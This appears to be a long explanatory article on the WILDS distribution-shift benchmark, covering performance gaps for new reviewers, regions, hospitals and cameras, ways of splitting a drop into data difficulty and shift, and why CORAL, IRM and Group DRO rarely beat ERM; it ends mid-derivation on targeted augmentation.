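Accuracy is 3.5 points lower at the 10th percentile and about 3 points lower on average for new reviewers than for those seen in training. The drop is nearly the same in the validation and test sets, which contain different reviewers, so it is unlikely to result from how reviewers happened to be split between them.

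The gap between the average and the 10th percentile is 17.4 points for familiar test reviewers and 18.1 for new ones. The gap is therefore already large among familiar reviewers, and unfamiliarity adds little to it. In the satellite dataset FMoW, by contrast, the gap between regions opened up only in later years. The 18.1-point drop that WILDS reports for the product reviews compares the average with the 10th percentile among the same new reviewers, so it doesn't measure the effect of moving to new people.

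The model never receives the reviewer's identity, but familiarity may help because the model learns the phrases that a particular person uses with a particular rating, or the kinds of product that person buys. Koh and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Geva and colleagues in which language models did well on examples from crowdworkers who were common in the training data but failed to generalize to new crowdworkers. The models had apparently learned the habits of individual workers along with the task. A smaller effect of the same kind could explain the 3.5-point difference.

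### When the text doesn't settle the rating

Koh and colleagues acknowledge that some people's reviews may give little indication of their ratings. As with CivilComments, there is too little data to check this by training a model on the worst-served group alone. The 133 reviewers in the bottom tenth supply only about 10,000 labelled reviews, compared with 245,502 in the training set.

The paper's examples show the difficulty. One reviewer writes that a product works well but tilts forward a little, and gives it four stars. The reviewer who complained about the fading shoes gave them five. *Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators* (2025) includes rules for scoring Amazon reviews with a language model. An overwhelmingly positive review gets five stars, and a generally positive one with minor criticisms gets four. These rules match the rating for the tilting product but not the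 one for the shoes, whose reviewer was more generous.

A reviewer who always gives five stars unless a product breaks follows a consistent rule, which a model could learn from a few of that person's earlier ratings. Koh and colleagues suggest methods that adapt predictions to each user. These could help with such reviewers, but would not help with someone who writes the same praise for three-star and five-star products. The results for familiar reviewers don't show which type is more common, because the baseline had no direct way to identify who wrote each review. It reached only 57.3% accuracy at the 10th percentile, despite training on an average of 196 reviews from each reviewer.

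Having too few examples of some star ratings in the training data doesn't seem to be the main problem. When the team weighted the five ratings equally in training, accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile fell from 53.8% to 52.0%, and average accuracy fell from 71.9% to 68.6%. But on CivilComments, balancing the two classes produced most of the improvement in the worst group's accuracy.

Language models have improved greatly since 2021, which should help with sarcasm or complicated opinions but not with ratings that the text doesn't determine. Two studies from October 2025 still used Amazon reviews to test ways of predicting a model's failures without labels. Yu and colleagues included 39 models trained on Amazon-WILDS in their benchmark and found that existing prediction methods generally fail on natural shifts. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled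 Data?* had models judge whether a predicted label for a review was wrong. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 67.4% of the time on Amazon reviews, compared with 73.4% for a simple linear model. Neither study compares individual reviewers, so neither shows how much newer models have helped the bottom tenth of reviewers.

### Later years, other products and another website

Koh and colleagues also tried splitting the Amazon reviews by year and by product category. They left these versions out of WILDS because most of the performance drops were modest. Both experiments used BERT, a larger relative of DistilBERT.

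For the split by year, the model trained on a million reviews from 2000 to 2013. It scored 75.0% on reviews from that period and 76.0% on reviews from 2014 to 2018, but the later reviews may be easier. To check, the team trained another model on reviews from the later years. It scored higher than the first model in each of those years, but by at most 1.1 points (in 2018), so the shift in time lowered accuracy only slightly.

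For the split by category, the model trained on books, films and television, home and kitchen goods, and electronics. It scored 75.4% on these four categories. On 18 of 23 unseen categories it did better than that, with 91.2% on gift cards, while luxury beauty products came lowest at 69.4%. Again, the categories differ in difficulty, so the team compared the model with others trained on each target category:

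- On clothing, shoes and jewellery, the model scored 75.2%, against 83.0% for a model trained on that category.
- On pet supplies, it scored 76.8%, against 78.8%.
- On most other categories, the difference was smaller or absent.

Some of the comparison models had far fewer reviews to train on, which lowers their scores and may hide a real drop.

Variety in the training data helped. A model trained on the same number of reviews, but only of books, did worse than the four-category model on 20 of the 23 unseen categories. One of the exceptions was the Kindle Store, where the two models did about equally well, perhaps because Kindle reviews are mostly about books.

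The team ran similar tests on Yelp reviews, mostly of local businesses. A model trained on reviews from 2006 to 2013 was 76.0% accurate on later ones, and training on the later years instead raised accuracy by at most about 3 points. A separately trained model averaged 71.5% on new reviewers, slightly above its 70.9% on reviewers seen in training. Its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 56.0% in both groups.

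Chance affects the gap between the average and the 10th percentile more on Yelp than on Amazon, because each Yelp reviewer supplies only 25 test reviews. The measured gap is 15.5 points on Yelp and 18.1 on Amazon. If all Yelp reviewers were equally predictable, the 10th percentile would still be 60.1%, a gap of 11.4 points. The measured 10th percentile is 56.0%, just one correct prediction lower, since each one adds 4 points to a reviewer's accuracy. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, real differences between reviewers would cause a gap of roughly 10 points on Yelp and about 17 on Amazon.

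## Measuring how much of the drop the shift causes

Whenever a model scores lower on new domains in WILDS, the shift may have hurt the model, or the new data may be harder for any model. The WILDS team had to allow for this when it tested a review model on new product categories, because some categories are easier than others. Koh and colleagues illustrate the problem with wheat. Some regions grow it more densely than others, and tightly packed heads are harder to tell apart. If the test fields are denser than the European training fields, a model will probably score lower on them, but so might a model trained only on those test fields.

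Write A→B for the score of a model trained on data A and tested on data B. The usual drop then splits into two parts:

(train→train) − (train→test) = [(train→train) − (test→test)] + [(test→test) − (train→test)]

The left-hand bracket compares two models, each evaluated on the kind of data it was trained on, so it measures how much harder the test data is. It is negative if the test data is easier. The right-hand bracket compares two models on the same test data, so it measures how much performance a model loses by training on a different kind of data.

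### Five ways to get an in-distribution score

A test-to-test comparison measures the right-hand bracket directly. It holds the test data fixed and changes only the training data. A fair comparison needs as many labelled training examples from the test domains as the official training set contains. With fewer, the model trained on the test domains is weaker than it should be, and the comparison underestimates the effect of the shift. No WILDS dataset has enough examples to spare, so the team used this comparison only on data it left out of the benchmark.

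A mixed-to-test comparison needs less data. The team replaced part of the training set with examples from the test domains, usually keeping the set the same size, and scored the new model on the remaining test data. This tends to understate the effect of the shift, because the model has to fit both kinds of data at once. The comparison also tests whether one model can do well on both kinds. If no model can, even after training on both, a better training method is unlikely to help.

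Mixing can also overstate the effect of the shift. In RxRx1, the cell dataset, each well on a laboratory plate supplies two images. The team moved one image from each test well into training and tested on the other, so the model trained on a labelled image from every well it was tested on. Part of its advantage may come from learning features of the individual wells rather than of the experimental batch.

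The easiest option is a train-to-train comparison, which tests one model on held-out data from its training domains and then on the new domains. It needs no extra labels from the test domains, but it uses two different test sets, so any difference in difficulty between them counts as part of the drop. Koh and colleagues consider it safe for the camera-trap and code-repository datasets, where they randomly assigned many domains to training and testing.

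On other datasets, the train-to-train drop can overstate or understate the effect of the shift. For wheat, the train-to-train drop is 25.9 points (77.1% against 51.2%), but the mixed-to-test drop is only 13.7. For RxRx1, the train-to-train drop is 6.0 points (35.9% against 29.9%) and the mixed-to-test drop is 9.9, which suggests that the test batches are easier than the training batches. Koh and colleagues attribute this mainly to the mix of cell types. Models do worse on U2OS cells, which make up 9% of the training batches (3 of 33) and 7% of the test batches (1 of 14). But that difference in shares can't change accuracy by more than 2 points, and the two ID scores differ by 3.9, so the test batches are probably easier for other reasons too.

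CivilComments and Amazon are scored on groups for which the model performs poorly. For these two datasets, the WILDS team compared that score with the model's average score. This comparison requires no new data or training, but it can't distinguish a group that the model has learned poorly from one whose examples are noisier or harder to judge.

The last option is a random split, which shuffles all the data before dividing it. WILDS uses this for molecules because each test molecule has a unique scaffold, so there are no others with the same scaffold to move into training. The random test set differs from the official one, so a difference in difficulty could again explain part of the drop. Koh and colleagues argue that it explains little, since the proportions of positive and missing labels are similar across the official sets. That is weak evidence, because labels can be equally common in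 two sets but harder to predict in one. They also expect the random split to understate the drop. At least a tenth of all the molecules have unique scaffolds, so even a random test set contains molecules whose scaffolds don't appear in training.

### The ten gaps

These are the 2021 results for models trained with ERM. Higher scores are better on every dataset.

| Dataset | Comparison | ID | OOD | Gap |
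|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments | Average against worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
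| Amazon | Average against 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

The gaps can't be ranked against one another because some are in points of accuracy, while others are in macro F1, average precision or correlation. Even among the accuracy gaps, RxRx1's 9.9 points are a quarter of its ID score, while Py150's 7.5 points are only a tenth.

The choice of comparison can also change which shift appears to cause the larger drop. In the table, the hospital shift looks much worse than the wheat shift, with a drop of 22.9 points against 13.7. When both are measured the same way, wheat has the larger drop, at 25.9 points against 22.9 with train-to-train comparisons and 13.7 against 11.9 with mixed-to-test comparisons.

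Mixed-to-test gaps may not be comparable across datasets, since the share of test-domain data in the mixed training set varies. It was about half for FMoW, two fifths for RxRx1, a quarter for GlobalWheat and less than 2% for Camelyon17.

All the ID scores are also a little low, because Koh and colleagues chose settings to do well on OOD validation data. They conclude that the table slightly underestimates the gaps.

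### What training on the test domains recovers

For Camelyon17, the team added one of the test hospital's ten slides to the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. With ten runs of each model, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 4 to 20 points, so the gain is unlikely to be luck, but its size is uncertain. Koh and colleagues expect that adding more than one slide would raise accuracy further, so the 11.9-point gain probably underestimates how much accuracy is lost because the hospital is new. The official gap of 22.9 points may overestimate that loss, since it also includes the effect of new slides.

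For PovertyMap, the team drew a training set of the usual size from all 23 countries. In the test countries, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth rose from 0.46 to 0.60 for rural villages and from 0.59 to 0.65 for urban areas. The same model reached 0.61 for rural villages in the original training countries, so the test countries don't seem to be harder. However, some of the gain may come from overlapping images of nearby villages, as in the ID test.

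The team scored each set of wheat photographs separately, so the results show where a shift lowers accuracy. The middle columns of this table give the two models' accuracy on the same photographs.

| Photographs | Trained partly on the test sites | Trained on Europe only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 78.3% | 77.1% | 1.2 |
| Manhattan, Kansas, May 2017 (grain filling) | 73.3% | 48.9% | 24.4 |
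| Maricopa, Arizona, April 2020 | 48.9% | 17.9% | 31.0 |
| Maricopa, Arizona, March 2020 | 34.7% | 16.0% | 18.7 |

The March photographs from Maricopa have the lowest score of the 21 sets, but the model lost fewer points there than on any of the four Kansas sets. The Kansas fields are fairly easy for a model that has trained on some of them, so labelling a few more photographs there would probably help more than you would expect from the raw scores. The Kansas sets differ mainly in the wheat's stage of growth and have similar scores, so growth stage is probably not the main cause of the drop.

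Some sets are too small to interpret individually. One from Australia has eight test photographs in this comparison, and 88% of the photographs in the full set contain no wheat heads. A photograph with no wheat heads scores either 0% or 100%, so the European model's result varied between runs with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. The overall average gives this set the same weight as the 100 photographs from Saskatoon.

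### The satellite gap in full

FMoW shows how far the answer can depend on the comparison. For the mixed-to-test comparison, the team trained a model on the same number of images as the official one, half from before 2013 and half from 2013 to 2018. Accuracy in the worst region gives two gaps:

- Train-to-train: 58.3 − 32.3 = 26.0 points.
- Mixed-to-test: 48.6 − 32.3 = 16.3 points.

The two gaps differ by 58.3 − 48.6 = 9.7 points. One reading is that the time shift causes 16.3 points of the drop and the other 9.7 arise because the later images are harder. Koh and colleagues take the 16.3 points as evidence that the shift causes most of the drop, which is reasonable, but the other 9.7 are more difficult to interpret.

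The later images are not much harder overall. The mixed model scored 59.0% on all the early images and 57.4% on all the later ones. Any large difference in difficulty would have to be concentrated in particular regions.

The subtraction also compares different regions, usually Europe on the early images and Africa on the later ones. In Africa, the official model's accuracy fell by 36.8 points. The mixed model averaged 48.6% in its worst region, so its average accuracy in Africa must be at least that high. Training on later images therefore recovered at least 16.3 points of the drop, leaving at most 20.5.

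Those remaining points may be lost because the later African images are harder to classify, or because the mixed model was still trained on too few of them. Africa supplies only a small share of the images, and half of the mixed training set was from before 2013. Training models on increasing numbers of later African images could help separate the two explanations. If accuracy levelled off near 49%, the images would probably be hard for this kind of model, but if it kept rising, the mixed-to-test gap would be an underestimate of the drop caused by the shift.

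### The data that WILDS turned down

Among the datasets that WILDS left out, the records of police stops in New York show most clearly that a poor score can have causes other than a shift. The team set the model's threshold so that it found 60% of all weapons, then measured precision, the share of flagged people who had a weapon. Precision was 13.5% for Black pedestrians, 18.3% for Hispanic pedestrians and 36.2% for white pedestrians. When the team trained a model on the same number of stops, but only of Black pedestrians, precision for that group was 13.1%, slightly lower than before. Training only on stops in the Bronx, the borough with the lowest precision, didn't help there either (7.4% against 7.5%).

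Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that found Black people stopped on this suspicion were one-fifth as likely as white people to have a weapon. If officers stop one group on much weaker grounds, a model will tend to have lower precision for that group however it is trained. The team opposes the policing policy and any machine learning version of it, and studied the records only as an example of data shaped by biased policing.

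Accuracy did not drop substantially on BDD100K, a collection of photographs taken from cars. The model had to predict which of nine kinds of object, such as buses or pedestrians, appeared in each photograph. A model trained on photographs from New York scored 87.9% on other New York photographs and 86.9% on photographs from California. A model trained on a mix of photographs from daytime and other times scored 87.1% on a similar mix and 89.7% on photographs not taken in daylight.

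These are train-to-train comparisons, so they could also hide a drop. If darker photographs contained fewer kinds of object, they might be easier, and a model that lost accuracy because of darkness could still score higher on them. The drop also depends on the task. Koh and colleagues note that earlier researchers found worse results at night on related tasks, such as drawing a box around each object. Noticing a car's tail lights in the dark is easier than outlining the car. The small drops therefore don't show that a self-driving system would cope with the same change.

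ENCODE, the genomics data, asks where a protein binds to DNA in different types of cell. For one protein, called MAX, models trained on several cell types had an average precision of 68.3 on those types and 45.0 on liver cells, a drop of 23.3 points. The team also trained models on liver cells alone, using other parts of the genome. They scored only 57.6. This is a rare case in which both brackets of the formula are available:

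68.3 − 45.0 = (68.3 − 57.6) + (57.6 − 45.0) = 10.7 + 12.6

Nearly half of the apparent drop came from liver being harder to predict. The liver data came from a human donor and was noisier than data from many of the laboratory-grown cells. The team also tested models on another protein, JUND, using each cell type in turn as the test set. Models trained on several cell types scored 54.1 on those same types, while models trained and tested on one type at a time averaged 62.4. A single model couldn't fit all the types well even without a shift, perhaps because it was too small or lacked some necessary input.

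Training was also unstable. In one JUND experiment, the ID test score had a standard deviation of 8.4 points between runs. For MAX models tested on liver, runs that did better on the validation cells tended to do worse on the test cells, so choosing a model by its validation score would have tended to pick a worse one.

### Why the gaps are not a failure rate

Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large drops, so we can't use the ten gaps to estimate how often real deployments fail. The rejected data includes some counterexamples, but we can't estimate the rate from it either, because the team didn't draw its candidates at random from deployed systems and published detailed results for only some of them.

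The test for inclusion was also stricter for some datasets than for others. The team excluded the police records after training on the worst-served groups failed to improve the model's performance on them. CivilComments and Amazon stayed in WILDS even though they have too little data for the same experiment. With more data, the team might have excluded one of them too.

This also matters when choosing a training method. A method that gives up some accuracy on familiar data to gain more under a shift will look good on WILDS, where every dataset has a large drop. In a deployment like the New York photographs, where accuracy falls by one point in California, the same method could make the model worse.

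### Splitting a drop and predicting it

Since 2021, researchers have developed more detailed ways to split a drop in performance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from this formula for the change in a model's average loss:

E₁[loss] − E₀[loss] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

E₀ is an average over the original data and E₁ is an average over the new data. Z₀ is the expected loss on a given input if its answer follows the original pattern, and Z₁ is the expected loss if its answer follows the new one. The part in round brackets comes from a change in the mix of inputs, and the rest from changes in the answers to the same inputs.

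Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of clear photographs and 40% of blurred ones. In the original data, 80% of the photographs are clear, so the model's error rate is 16%. In the new data, 30% are clear, which raises the error rate to 31%. If people in the new place also label blurred photographs differently, so that the model misclassifies 50% of them, the error rate becomes 38%. Of the 22-point rise, 15 points come from the change in the mix of photographs and 7 from the change in labeling.

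The 15 points don't mean the same thing as a mixed-to-test gap. Training on the new data would recover none of them if blurred photographs are hard for any model, but it might recover most if the model had seen too few blurred photographs. DISDE, the method of Cai and colleagues, comes closer to separating these cases because it counts rare or absent inputs separately. But it still evaluates one model on two datasets, while a mixed-to-test comparison evaluates two models on the same data and so directly shows what different training would achieve.

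The 2025 paper's method, SHIFT, also searches for subgroups in which performance fell sharply. The user first sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum drop to look for. The method would suit a case like FMoW, where someone looking only at the average would miss the much larger drop in Africa.

Images and text are harder to analyse than tables of numbers. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) gives confidence intervals for each part of a drop, but it assumes that the old and new inputs overlap, and for images or text it must use summaries of them. Slides from a new hospital may break the assumption if their colours never appeared in training. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual measure of a changed relation between input and answer isn't well defined when the two sets of inputs don't match.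 The paper proposes a replacement and an algorithm, DataShifts, to estimate it from samples.

Comparing how models do on each other's data can also confuse the two causes, because a model may fail on unfamiliar inputs even if the relation between input and correct answer is the same. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, avoids this by training two classifiers to predict which dataset an example came from. One uses only the input, and the other also uses the answer. If the answer doesn't improve the prediction, the relation is the same in both datasets. However, a poor input-only classifier can make the relation seem to have changed when it hasn't, and a poor classifier of inputs and answers can hide a real change.

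All these methods need labelled examples from the new place to detect a changed relation. Yu and colleagues tested ten methods that try to predict performance without such labels, and two of the better ones are simple. ATC chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled validation examples above it matches the model's accuracy. It then predicts that accuracy on the new data will equal the share of unlabelled examples above that threshold. Agreement uses how often different models give the same answer. The table shows how well each method ranked 30 to 90 trained models by their true performance, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

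| Dataset | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| FMoW | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| CivilComments | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Amazon | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 |

Yu and colleagues count a method as effective if its correlation is above 0.7, so both methods pass on four of the six WILDS datasets. This is better than their overall conclusion suggests, which is that current methods generally fail on natural shifts. But on the hospital data, Agreement tended to rank the worse models higher. Two of the other methods passed there, but each fell below 0.7 on FMoW or Amazon. A developer without labels has no sure way to know which method to trust.

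A method can also rank models correctly but misjudge how much their accuracy drops. If it overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points, its rank correlation would still be 1. It could help a hospital choose between models, but not decide whether the best one was accurate enough to use.

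## Training on several labelled domains

Training on labelled data from the test domains can recover much of the performance lost to a shift, as the mixed-to-test comparisons found, but developers often have no such data. They do have training data from several domains, with each example labelled by domain. A training method can use these domain labels to favour patterns that hold in every training domain, since those patterns may also hold in a new one. Koh and colleagues tested three such methods in 2021. Outside CivilComments, only one of the methods' 25 scores was higher than the corresponding score for ERM, which ignores domain labels.

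### CORAL, IRM and Group DRO

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer turns the features into an answer. CORAL tries to make the features look alike in every domain. At each training step, it takes a few examples from each of several domains. For each domain, it computes the mean of every feature and the covariances, which describe how much the features vary and which ones rise and fall together. It then minimizes

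average loss + λ × (differences between domains in feature means and covariances)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If one hospital's slides are more purple than another's, a feature that measures purple has a different mean there, and the penalty pushes the network to stop using it. CORAL's inventors designed it for unsupervised adaptation, where it matches labelled training data to unlabeled data from the target. In the 2021 test, it could only match the training domains to one another.

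Invariant risk minimization (IRM) was made for domain generalization. It looks for features for which the same last layer is the best one in every domain. Checking this exactly would mean refitting the last layer for each domain at every step, so the practical version uses a shortcut. It multiplies the model's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and measures how quickly the loss in each domain would change if w moved. The objective is

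Σ [loss in domain d + λ × (slope of that loss at w = 1)²]

If a model relies on a pattern that is stronger in one domain than in another, its outputs will be too small in the first and too large in the second, so the slopes won't both be zero.

Group DRO, designed for subpopulation shift, minimizes the highest loss in any training domain:

max over d of (loss in domain d)

Group DRO keeps a weight for each domain. At each step, it multiplies each weight by exp(0.01 × that domain's current loss) and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. A domain whose loss stays high therefore gradually gains influence over training.

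Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a small example to show how these ideas differ. Their equations could describe a river, with X₁ as rainfall, Y as the water level and X₂ as the reading on a gauge, all measured as differences from the average:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Rainfall also has variance σ², which is 10 in one training region and 20 in the other. The best prediction of the water level from both inputs is

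(X₁ + σ² × X₂) / (σ² + 1)

This puts 91% of the weight on the gauge in the first region and 95% in the second. A model that uses only rainfall is less accurate, but its best weight on rainfall is 1 in both regions. If the gauge is broken in a third region, only the rainfall model still works.

ERM relies on the gauge, and so does a method that minimizes the worst training loss, because the gauge lowers the loss in both regions. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, such a method is equivalent to minimizing a weighted average of the training losses. Matching feature distributions, as CORAL does, fails because rainfall varies more in the second region, so the penalty discourages the model from using the one input that would carry over to a new region. IRM can pick out rainfall because rainfall has the same relation to the water level in both regions.

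### The 2021 results

The table gives OOD test scores in each dataset's official metric, where higher is better.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
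| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

CORAL and IRM have no wheat scores because they are hard to adapt to drawing boxes around wheat heads. The only gain over ERM outside CivilComments is CORAL's 1.8 points on the camera traps. That gain may be due to chance, since each method had only three runs, and CORAL scored 3.5 points below ERM on photos from cameras seen in training.

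Some of the losses, such as CORAL's 0.6 points on FMoW, may also be due to chance. Others are far too large for that. IRM halved the score on the camera traps and cut accuracy on RxRx1 from 29.9% to 8.2%. On the hospital data, CORAL averaged 59.5% and ERM 70.3% over ten runs each, which is a clear difference.

Even on CivilComments, the CORAL and IRM penalties seem to have contributed little. Both methods sampled four groups of comments equally, and that sampling alone gives 66.2%.

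The comparison somewhat favours ERM. The team tuned settings such as the learning rate for ERM and mostly reused them for the other methods, tuning only the penalty weights for CORAL and IRM. On some datasets, the domains the methods used in training also differed from those used in scoring. For FMoW, the methods treated years as domains, while the score depends on regions, so Group DRO's objective did not specifically include accuracy in Africa.

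Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tuned every method separately and still found no clear winner over ERM. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets, and compared ERM with eight other methods, including CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method on every test domain and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the best of the other methods, CORAL, averaged 67.2%.

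Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. On PACS, the set of photographs and drawings, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They attribute this mainly to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. Some of the gains in earlier papers may therefore have come from comparing a new method with a weak version of ERM. They acknowledge that the other methods might also improve with the same care.

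### Why the methods didn't help

On most of the WILDS datasets, models trained with CORAL or IRM did best on the validation data with the smallest penalty weight tried. The weights tried were 0.1, 1 and 10 for CORAL and 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for IRM.

Even with a tiny penalty, these methods differ from ERM because they also sample every domain equally. A camera with a handful of photographs then supplies as many training examples as one with thousands, so the model repeatedly trains on the same few images. This could account for some of the drop in performance, though the team didn't test it separately. In a related experiment, giving every species equal weight in training, much as macro F1 does in scoring, lowered the camera-trap score from 31.0 to 26.2.

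On the molecule dataset, the penalties kept the network from fitting even its training data. ERM reached an average precision of 36.1 on the training set, compared with 20.0 for CORAL and 15.9 for IRM. The domains are molecular scaffolds, which contain only 7.8 training molecules each on average, and Koh and colleagues point out that the methods were designed for larger groups.

Small batches make the penalties hard to estimate on other datasets too. By default, each batch held eight examples from each domain it sampled. The camera-trap batches held 16 photographs, so each covered two of the 243 cameras. The ResNet-50 used there produces 2,048 features, so CORAL compares about two million variances and covariances using eight photographs from each camera, and much of the difference it penalizes must be noise.

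Koh and colleagues suggest that a biased estimate of the penalty may explain IRM's especially poor score on the camera traps, but they haven't confirmed this. Squaring a noisy slope would overestimate the penalty, so the usual method estimates the slope twice, from separate examples, and multiplies the two estimates. This works if the two sets of examples are independent. But suppose a camera has only two photographs, with slopes of +1 and −1. The average slope is 0, so the true penalty is 0, but if one photograph goes into each set, the product is always −1. Training can then lower the objective by pushing the two slopes further apart, which doesn't make the model more consistent across cameras.

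Better estimates wouldn't help where the methods enforce the wrong kind of similarity. The RxRx1 experiments use different types of cell, so making their features match can remove real biological information. Batch effects can also resemble treatment effects. For example, a richer growth medium and a genetic treatment may both make cells multiply, so a network made insensitive to cell growth to cancel the effect of the medium would also fail to detect the effect of the treatment.

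Even a method that succeeds on every training domain may fail on a new one. Group DRO can limit the error on any mixture of three training hospitals, but a fourth hospital isn't a mixture of the other three. IRM does have a guarantee for new domains, which Arjovsky and colleagues prove for linear models trained on sufficiently varied domains. If the data has d input variables and the model keeps r independent combinations of them, the guarantee requires more than

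d − r + d/r

training domains. With 100 variables and 10 combinations, that is more than 100 domains, while Camelyon17 has three and its network isn't linear. Arjovsky and colleagues consider this requirement pessimistic, since two domains were often enough in their experiments.

### Choosing which model to keep

Every training run produces a series of models, and every method has settings to choose. The developer has to pick one model without seeing the test domains. WILDS uses the OOD validation set for this, and Koh and colleagues checked that decision by also choosing ERM models on ID validation data. OOD validation was better by 4.5 points on Camelyon17, although that gain could be luck, by 1.2 points on the camera traps and by 0.9 on FMoW. It made no difference on PovertyMap, Amazon or Py150. These results weakly support using OOD validation.

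It can still mislead. These are the average accuracies on the hospital data:

| Method | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| CORAL | 86.2% | 59.5% |
| IRM | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO | 85.5% | 68.4% |

All three methods did slightly better than ERM at the validation hospital and worse at the test hospital. A developer who chose a method by its validation score would have picked CORAL or IRM, which scored about 11 and 6 points lower than ERM, respectively, at the test hospital.

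Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached the opposite conclusion about validation data in DomainBed. They compared two realistic ways to choose a model. One uses held-out images from the training domains, like ID validation in WILDS. The other, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, is closer to OOD validation. It leaves out each training domain in turn, trains a model on the rest, and scores the model on the domain left out. It then picks the settings with the best average score and retrains on all the training domains. With ERM, average test accuracy was 67.0% using held-out images and 63.8% using leave-one-domain-out.

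Most of that gap comes from one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, where ERM's accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. The difference averages only 0.8 points over the other six datasets. Colored MNIST has three domains, so when one is held out for testing and another for validation, the model trains on only one. Settings that work well when training on one domain may work poorly for the final model, which trains on two.

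Koh and colleagues suggest similar reasons for the disagreement. WILDS datasets tend to have many more domains, while DomainBed datasets have a few that can differ as much as cartoons and photographs. A model's performance on a held-out cartoon domain may be a poor guide to its performance on photographs, whereas its performance on 32 held-out cameras is a reasonable guide to its performance on another 48. Unlike DomainBed, WILDS also doesn't retrain the model with the validation domains included.

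Domains held out for OOD validation can't be used for training, and the WILDS comparison doesn't measure the effect of losing them. In Camelyon17, the fourth hospital's labelled patches never enter training, whichever validation set the team uses, so the results don't show whether that hospital would be more useful as training data. A project with hundreds of cameras can easily spare a few dozen for validation, but the choice is harder for a project with four hospitals.

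Model selection can also hide a method's benefits. In Colored MNIST, the colour of a digit predicts its label well in some domains, but the relation reverses in another. IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when the researchers chose models using held-out images from the training domains. When they used images from the test domain instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. The IRM runs thus included models that relied less on colour, but ordinary validation didn't select them, because using colour raises accuracy on the training domains. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives the same explanation for why models with high validation accuracy sometimes do badly on the test domain. Choosing models on the test domain isn't possible in practice, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose a model.

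### Changing the training data

The largest gains on the hospital data came from altering the training images while keeping ERM's objective. This approach, data augmentation, adds changed copies of the training examples, such as rotated or recoloured images. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* that an augmentation should randomize the features that mislead a model in a new domain and preserve those that remain useful there.

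The background of a camera-trap photograph shows both the habitat and details specific to that location. The position of a particular tree doesn't help a model identify animals elsewhere, but the habitat does, since an elephant is more likely in a savanna than in a Guatemalan forest. One method cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a background from another training camera, using only cameras that have also photographed that species. This scrambles the details of each location but roughly preserves the habitat.

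On the WILDS camera traps, the method scored 36.5 at new cameras, compared with 30.2 for training without augmentation and 33.3 for the best of the other methods tested. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera scored 34.7, so restricting the backgrounds to the same habitat accounts for 1.8 points of the gain. On bird calls recorded by different microphones, a similar restriction to the same region added 4.1 points.

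For the tumour slides, they randomly varied the strength of the two dyes, which Tellez and colleagues had already found effective. Accuracy at the test hospital reached 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best alternative. The alternatives on both datasets included CORAL, IRM and general-purpose augmentations. Methods that try to remove all differences between domains mostly did worse on the camera traps than training without augmentation.

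Gao and colleagues also explain the advantage mathematically, using a linear model with unlimited examples from each domain. Let D be the number of training domains and p the number of features that vary between domains. Some of these features are useful everywhere and the rest are misleading. Write C for the extra error of a model that ignores all p features, compared with the best possible linear model. If D is smaller than p, the expected extra error of ordinary training is at least

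C × (1 − D/p)

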